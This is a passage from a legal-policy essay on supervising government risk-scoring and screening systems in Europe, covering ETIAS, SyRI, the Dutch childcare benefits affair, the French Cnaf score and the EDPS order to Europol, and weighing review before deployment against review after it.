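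The Central Unit has 12 hours to verify a hit. If the software has confused the applicant with a wanted woman of the same name, the unit deletes the false hit, and the system issues the authorisation if there are no other hits. This check is much less useful to an applicant flagged by an indicator, because the unit can confirm that she is 28 and lives in a certain city, but not whether this makes her a risk.

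If the match is confirmed or doubts remain, a national unit takes over. The responsible state is generally the one whose data produced the hit. If several states supplied data, an order of priority applies, starting with arrest alerts. If no state supplied data, as with a hit based only on an indicator, the responsible state is the one the applicant plans to visit first, in this case Belgium.

Article 26 is stricter than the GDPR on indicator hits. The national unit may "in no circumstances" decide automatically on the basis of such a hit, and it must assess the risks individually in all cases. It can ask the applicant for documents and, exceptionally, invite her to an interview. The official must record the result and the justification in the file, which would let a supervisor see whether the official did more than accept the hit.

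The national unit normally has to decide within 96 hours of the application. If the Central Unit uses its 12 hours and another state takes the 60 it has to give an opinion, the official has only 24 hours left. A careful official can still get more time by requesting further information.

The official must refuse the application if SIS contains an entry ban on the applicant or lists the applicant's passport as lost or stolen. A human signs the refusal, but the alert determines it, so the applicant's protection depends on checking that the alert concerns the right person and is still valid.

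The unit can also approve an application but attach a flag recommending a closer check at the border. Only the border authorities can see this flag, so the applicant may be taken aside on arrival without knowing why. She also has no refusal to appeal, because her application was approved.

### Who is responsible when another state objects?

Suppose Belgium is responsible, but the hit also involves data from Germany. The German unit must give a reasoned opinion, and if that opinion is negative, Belgium must refuse the authorisation. If the German unit does not reply, its opinion is treated as positive. Belgium may, however, issue the authorisation despite a negative opinion from Europol if it records its reasons.

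The refusal email must name the Belgian unit, state the ground and explain how to appeal. The ground can be as brief as "poses a security risk", and the Regulation does not require the email to mention Germany. If Belgium refuses because of a German objection, it does not have to add its own reasons to the file, though the file will contain the German opinion.

This falls short of what the Court required in the Dutch visa cases. Belgium can comply by naming Germany and giving more specific reasons, and the Charter probably obliges it to do so. The applicant appeals in Belgium under Belgian law, but if the courts follow the visa judgment, she will have to contest Germany's objection in Germany.

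Responsibility for the data is also divided. Frontex is the controller for processing in the central system, so it answers for this processing under data protection law. Eu-LISA is responsible for information security, and each national unit is responsible for its own state's processing. An applicant can ask either the Central Unit or the responsible national unit to correct data stored in ETIAS, and must get a reply within 30 days. But only the state that entered a SIS alert can correct it.

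It is also sometimes unclear which data protection rules apply. The GDPR covers national units' decisions on applications, but the Law Enforcement Directive applies when competent authorities assess applications to prevent or investigate terrorism or serious crime. Palmiotto reports criticism that the Regulation does not separate the two clearly enough. If one official examines migration and security risks in the same file, the applicant may not know which rights of access she has.

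Someone harmed by unlawful processing can claim compensation from the Member State or from eu-LISA, but either is exempt if it proves that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage. Placing this burden of proof on the authorities is sensible because a traveller outside the EU cannot find out where the error arose, although she must still choose whom to sue.

### Who keeps checking the system?

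The Central Unit must evaluate its indicators once they are in use and regularly audit their effect on fundamental rights. An independent Fundamental Rights Guidance Board sees these audits and the Screening Board's files. The Guidance Board's members come from the EDPS, the EDPB, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and Frontex's fundamental rights office and consultative forum.

The Guidance Board makes recommendations to the Screening Board, which must consider them when it advises the Central Unit. The Guidance Board therefore influences the decision only indirectly, and it cannot suspend a discriminatory indicator. It must publish an annual report, but the Regulation does not require it to publish each recommendation. Publishing them anyway would make its warnings harder for Frontex to ignore.

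The data protection authorities have stronger powers. The EDPS must have the Central Unit and eu-LISA audited at least every three years, and can demand their documents and logs and enter their premises at any time. National authorities must do the same for the national units. The logs record the software's hits, the result of the verification and who carried it out. ETIAS has a fixed timetable for independent inspection, which passenger screening lacks, although three years is long when the risks can change every six months.

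Police access to stored applications is less well supervised. Europol may request data for investigations into terrorism and serious crime, but a specialised unit of its own officials first verifies the request. The Court rejected a similar arrangement for Belgium's Passenger Information Unit because the reviewer was not a third party. The same rule may not apply to ETIAS, because an ETIAS file may reveal less than a booking record. But a file can contain convictions and an occupation, and the legislature adopted this procedure before the Court set out its test of independence in *Prokuratuur*.

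### When will the AI Act apply?

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess the security, migration or health risk of people who intend to enter a Member State, which closely matches what ETIAS does. However, Article 111, as adopted in 2024, has a transitional rule for AI components of the EU's large databases, including ETIAS, SIS, the Visa Information System, Eurodac and the Entry/Exit System. Components placed on the market or put into service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act, except for its prohibitions, which apply regardless.

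If ETIAS started in early 2027, its AI components could screen travellers for more than three years without having to meet the high-risk requirements. The requirements might apply sooner if ETIAS started after August 2027, depending on whether eu-LISA had put the components into service by then.

The screening rules may not count as AI under the AI Act. The Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people, such as software that only compares an application with indicators written by the Central Unit. This could change if the unit used machine learning to find or apply the indicators. Pesch and Boehm discuss potential uses of such models in ETIAS in the volume edited by Hofmann and Pflücke. If the software continues to apply only human-written rules, the AI Act will not require anyone to test whether an indicator discriminates, and applicants will depend on the checks in the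 ETIAS Regulation and data protection law.

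## Does it matter whether supervision comes before or after deployment?

EU law combines checks before and after deployment for most systems, including ETIAS, but supervisors have limited staff, and governments have to decide where to use that staff. Lawyers and engineers have good arguments for supervising at either stage. Four European cases show how well those arguments apply in practice.

### Why check before first use?

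Review after deployment cannot undo some kinds of harm. If the benefits agency wrongly suspends a family's payments and the family loses its home, a court can order back payment two years later but cannot return the home. The CJEU relied on similar reasoning when it refused to let a later review replace prior approval of access to passenger records. Software makes this worse because it repeats the same mistake quickly. The fraud model in the earlier example wrongly flags 8,000 people a year, so if a court takes three years to rule, the model will have wrongly flagged 24,000 people by then.

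An early check also happens while the people responsible can still choose differently. The French family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), scores households for the risk that it has overpaid them by more than €600 over six months. In 2025, a working group of its ethics committee discussed how another threshold, such as €1,000, would change the results. The minutes, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), record that nobody could say without building another complete model, which would take a disproportionate amount of work. Simple statistics had not identified a better threshold, so the fund kept the one from 2018, although inflation had reduced its real value. The question would have been easier to answer before the statisticians selected their variables.

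Documents written before deployment also let later reviewers compare a system's results with what was expected of it. If the benefits agency records before launch that it expects one flag in five to be correct, it cannot claim two years later that it had expected one in nine.

### Why wait for evidence from use?

An assessment before launch is a forecast, and the people who make it may know little about how officials will use the system's results. Systems also change in use, so a supervisor that spends most of its budget on approvals may examine versions that are no longer in use a year later.

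Early rules can also block useful systems. This harm is hard to see because nobody knows who would have benefited from a blocked system, whereas the victims of a harmful system in use can complain. According to the French minutes, about 18% of recipient households have a long-lasting overpayment. If the fund chose households at random, roughly 82 of every 100 it checked would have no such error. A score that finds errors more often spares some of those households a check, and a ban on it would expose them to checks in order to prevent a harm that might not have occurred.

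This argument depends on the score working, which is disputed. The fund's new model identified overpayments better than the old one in tests between April and July 2025, according to Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025). La Quadrature du Net argues in court, using the fund's own statistics, that the score is less effective than other ways of selecting cases. Cnaf reported detecting more than €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. Those totals cover every method of detection, so they do not show what the score contributed.

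### SyRI

The legislation on SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), the Dutch system with the secret risk model, let public bodies pool their records for joint projects against fraud, often in poor neighbourhoods. These bodies included municipalities, the tax authority and the benefits agencies. The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, debts, housing, education and benefits. A separate organisation replaced the names with codes, combined the files and ran a risk model. The labour inspectorate then analysed the people the model flagged and reported those it thought worth investigating.

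Several checks took place before SyRI ran. The Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, both commented on the draft rules. The Council remarked that it could hardly think of any personal data that the rules' list left out. Neither body could veto the rules, and the government brought them into force in 2014 with the long list intact. The minister decided on each project after hearing a steering group made up of the bodies that wanted to use the system.

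Seven parties, including a human rights organisation, sued the state (ESCR-Net, *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, 2020). On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life, although it accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. The law neither required the state to tell people that it had processed their data nor provided for a comprehensive independent review before a project began. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because they had a low income or a migration background. It could not check whether the state had dealt with that risk because the model was secret.

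It is unclear how many people SyRI affected. Only a handful of projects started, but each could cover a whole neighbourhood. In 2019, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not yet uncovered a single case of fraud. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But in 2024, parliament approved another law on sharing data between public bodies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

An early check found the main fault six years before the judgment, but it failed because the government was free to ignore it. The court's later review was binding, but the court lacked the evidence to establish whether the software had treated anyone unfairly. It could rule against the legislation only because the text itself showed that safeguards were missing. If the same secret model had operated under a better-drafted law, the claimants would probably have had a much harder case.

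### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax administration settles the amount later. For years, the administration interpreted the law as requiring parents who could not prove part of their costs to repay the whole year's benefit. A missing signature or an unpaid contribution of a few hundred euros could leave a parent owing tens of thousands.

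From 2013, a self-learning risk model helped to choose whose applications officials would examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official received the highest-scoring applications with no explanation of the scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Special teams also investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to large groups of their clients, many of whom had done nothing wrong. The model was therefore only one cause of the affair, and no published figure shows how many of the victims it harmed. In all, the government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, some of whom lost their homes, jobs or marriages.

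Parents could object and go to court from the beginning, but for years this did not help most of them. The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had done so for too long. In March 2017, a senior lawyer in the tax administration advised her superiors that parents in one group of cases had been treated unlawfully and should receive compensation, but they did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group in a public report that August, and journalists and members of parliament pursued the matter until the wider pattern emerged.

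In July 2020, the data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the tax administration, the legislature and the courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Victims are entitled to at least €30,000.

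An early reviewer with a list of the model's inputs would have seen the nationality indicator without running any tests. But a technical assessment would have missed the repayment rule, which caused the worst harm, because the rule was not part of the software. Only an assessment that covered what happens to a parent after a flag would have found the rule and the simplest remedy, which was to reclaim only the part that the parent could not justify.

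The affair is also evidence against relying on courts after deployment. Each judge saw one family's paperwork. Parents did not know why the administration suspected them and often received incomplete or heavily redacted files, so neither they nor the judges could easily see that thousands of others were in the same position. The Ombudsman found the problem by comparing cases, which a judge hearing a single appeal normally does not do.

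### The French family benefits score

Cnaf calculates a new score every month for 13.8 million households, which include 32 million people. Local offices use it to decide whom to ask for documents or visit at home. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) emphasises that the score accounted for less than 1% of the 31.5 million checks in 2024. But most of those checks were automatic data exchanges. The score triggered 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks that staff carried out, or about 160,000. In 2021, it triggered 254,158, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026).

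The main complaint is that the score singles out people who are already poor or vulnerable. Lone-parent families account for 27% of the large, long-lasting overpayments the score is meant to find, but under the model the fund used from 2018, they received 49% of the highest 1% of scores.

Part of this difference comes from ranking. About 31% of lone-parent households have a long-lasting overpayment, compared with an average of 18%. If the software ranked households on this factor alone, it would put every lone parent ahead of every other household, although most of the errors are in other households. A ranking can therefore be statistically sound and still send inspectors overwhelmingly to one group. The question of whether the law allows this is now before the Conseil d'État.

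Fifteen organisations brought the case in October 2024, asking the court to annul the fund's refusal to abandon the score (La Quadrature du Net, *Application instituting proceedings*, 2024). They argue that the score discriminates directly and indirectly, and that it is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR because staff receive files sorted by score. Cnaf replies that it needs information on income and household composition to calculate benefits. The organisations answer that this does not justify using the same information to choose whom to inspect. Their argument is stronger, since a fund can calculate a lone parent's benefit correctly without treating lone parenthood as a reason for suspicion.

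Cnaf's other defence is stronger. Cnaf says that any selection method burdens someone, and that choosing households at random or by the size of their payments would shift the burden to different groups. At a committee meeting in October 2025, it added that without the score, inspectors might select files by their own criteria, which could also be biased. Neither point shows that the present burden is fair, but a court that bans the score will have to expect the burden to be distributed in some other way.

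The evidence on Article 22 is mixed. The working group noted that 37% of the files with scores of 0.9 or more were still unchecked after 12 months, which suggests that a high score does not automatically lead to a check. But it also noted that staff check almost all the files in the top 1%. Both can be true if many files score 0.9 or more without reaching the top 1%. For a household in the top 1%, the score then determines whether an inspection takes place, though not what the inspector concludes.

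The French rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, told the Conseil d'État in October 2025 that the score was discriminatory, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, and the coalition wants the court to refer the case to the CJEU. The court had not yet ruled when the claimants filed further observations in February, and they expected a hearing that spring.

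#### What the fund knew before it launched a new model

In January 2026, Cnaf replaced the 2018 model with one it had prepared much more openly. The ethics committee, which first met in March 2025, discussed the new model before launch. Its members include legal and technical experts and representatives of benefit recipients. The fund excluded nationality, sex and address from the start, as well as data on earlier checks and on how often people log in to their accounts. It chose a fairly simple statistical method so that people could see how much each variable counts. It also published the source code.

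These precautions did not remove the disparity. In pre-launch tests, most groups were over-represented among high scores about as much as under the 2018 model. Lone parents made up 43% of the top 5% of scores under the old model, and under the new one they made up 43% for periods before the fund began pre-filling income declarations and 40% for periods afterwards. Leaving out sensitive variables was a reasonable early rule, but it did little for lone parents because income, benefits and changes in circumstances still distinguish them from other households.

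The early check therefore found the problem but did not establish how much it would matter, which depends partly on how many households the fund inspects. The working group estimated that if staff checked the top 1% of scores, or 138,000 files, about half would belong to lone parents. If they checked five times as many, the share would fall to between 40% and 43%, but the number of lone-parent families inspected would roughly quadruple, from about 69,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000. An assessment that reported only percentages would omit this increase and make the second policy look fairer.

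The working group concluded that a full evaluation needs data from real use, and asked for similar studies on nationality and disability. The requests were sensible but came only weeks before the launch. The fund could have limited the number of checks until it had the results.

### The EDPS order to Europol

Europol, the EU's police agency, analyses data from national police forces. These forces used to send mostly small, selected files. Over time, they began to send very large ones, such as the full contents of seized phones and servers, which contain data on many people who merely exchanged a message with a suspect.

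The Europol Regulation of 2016 already allowed the agency to process data only on listed categories of people, including suspects, convicted criminals, their contacts, victims and witnesses. Europol could not assign most of the people in the new files to any category without analysing the files first, and it kept the data in the meantime.

The EDPS opened an inquiry into Europol on its own initiative in April 2019 and reprimanded the agency in September 2020. Europol took some measures but did not set a suitable time limit for keeping unsorted data. In January 2022, the EDPS therefore ordered it to delete data on people whom it could not link to crime. Europol had 12 months to sort the files it already held, and six months for each new one. The number of people affected was unknown because Europol had not established who was in the files. *The Guardian* reported that the files amounted to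 at least four petabytes.

The legislature responded within six months with a new regulation, in force from June 2022, that gave Europol up to 18 months to sort a file, extendable to three years. It also allowed the agency, under certain conditions, to keep processing files it had already received, including those covered by the order. The EDPS challenged these transitional provisions, but the EU's General Court dismissed the action as inadmissible in September 2023, without deciding whether the provisions were compatible with the Charter.

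The legislature had good reason to change the law, because an agency cannot know that a person in a seized file is irrelevant until it has looked. But allowing more time to check future files would have solved that problem. By also covering the old files, the legislature removed much of the order's practical effect and suggested to other agencies that they can sometimes hold out against their supervisor until the law changes.

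A check at launch would probably not have caught the fault, because Europol did not launch anything new. It did the same kind of work as before with ever larger files, and nothing forced anyone to reassess it. Requiring a new assessment once the files passed a certain size might have caught the fault. The later check succeeded as an investigation because the EDPS could inspect Europol without waiting for a complaint from people who did not know it held their data.

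### The four cases compared

| System | Could an earlier check have caught the fault? | What did later checks achieve? | What was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Yes. Advisers objected to the breadth of the data, but could not stop the system | A court ended it after six years | The risk model and evidence of its effects |
| Childcare benefits | Yes for the nationality indicator. The repayment rule needed an assessment of the whole procedure | Courts missed the problem for years. The Ombudsman, journalists and parliament exposed it | Reasons for suspicion, complete files and a comparison of cases |
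| French benefits score | Tests can show the disparity. Whether it is unlawful is disputed | Litigation and an ombudsman's opinion increased pressure on the fund | The old model's variables and results by group from actual checks |
| Europol files | Only if growth in the files had triggered a new assessment | The EDPS found the breach, then legislation overrode much of its order | The identity and role of the people in the files |

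In the Dutch cases, people who understood the problem warned about it long before anything changed. The Council of State did so before SyRI began, and the tax administration's lawyer did so while parents were still losing their benefits. Changing the date of either warning would have made little difference as long as the recipients could disregard it. Timing matters most when the supervisor can stop the system, because an early finding cannot prevent harm without that power.

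### How each check depends on the other

The French litigation shows how a lack of access to earlier records can hinder later review. The claimants sued over the 2018 model. In January 2026, while the case was under way, Cnaf published the code of that model's successor. The claimants formally requested the 2018 model's variables and weights on 28 January but still did not have them in February. They did have an internal study by Cnaf's statisticians of the people with high scores under both models, which Cnaf had given to its ethics committee. Cnaf told the court that the study was neither reliable nor significant.

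Replacing a model can also make a lawsuit partly obsolete. The claimants therefore added an alternative argument that the new version is also unlawful. French law lets the court consider changed circumstances in such cases and repeal a measure that has become unlawful since the authority adopted it. Without that rule, an authority could update its software every few years and leave judges to rule on versions no longer in use. But the court still needs the old version to judge past treatment.

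Assessment before deployment also depends on evidence from earlier use. To evaluate its new model before launch, Cnaf compared the model's scores with those of the 2018 model and with the checks that staff started in 2024. A fund introducing its first score would have had no such baseline. Even Cnaf's baseline was imperfect, because the new model was trained on data collected before March 2025, when a reform began to pre-fill some income declarations. Cnaf does not expect the reform to have its full effect on its checks until March 2027, so its assessment for 2026 rests partly on errors that people may no longer make.

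This favours introducing a risky system in stages. The authority could assess the system, then use it on a limited number of cases for a fixed period. Its use would end automatically unless someone renewed the approval after seeing the results. Amsterdam's trial of its welfare model worked roughly like this. It exposed only some residents to a biased model, and the city had not yet come to depend on the model. A limited trial would not have been enough for SyRI, because pooling a neighbourhood's records already intrudes on the privacy of everyone who lives there.

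### How far can the cases be trusted?

People know about these four systems because something went wrong or because well-organised critics said it had. Counting such cases cannot show whether supervision works better before or after deployment. Newspapers seldom report on a project that a data protection officer stopped at the planning stage, so famous cases understate how often early checks work. They also understate how often systems run for years without serious problems, and they leave out useful systems that an authority abandoned because the assessment looked too difficult.

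Studies that compare supervised and unsupervised systems avoid part of this problem, but they are scarce. One of the clearest followed up a 2018 audit of facial analysis software, which found that programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the programs and found that the three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

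This suggests that a public audit after deployment can lead to quick improvement, at least when it names the companies. But five companies are a small sample, the audited ones were not chosen at random, and Microsoft has more to lose from bad publicity than a benefits agency whose claimants cannot go elsewhere.

Evidence from New York City is less encouraging. Since 2023, employers there may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries and found 18. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools. The law also gives employers considerable freedom to decide that it doesn't cover their tool, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking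 the rules. The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks carries a similar risk, although companies that rely on the exemption must register.

The best experimental evidence on audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 on an experiment with 473 factories. For some of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Software bias is harder to measure than pollution, and the study did not compare early with late audits. But it gives a reason to worry about any assessment, before or after deployment, for which the organisation under review chooses and pays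 the reviewer.
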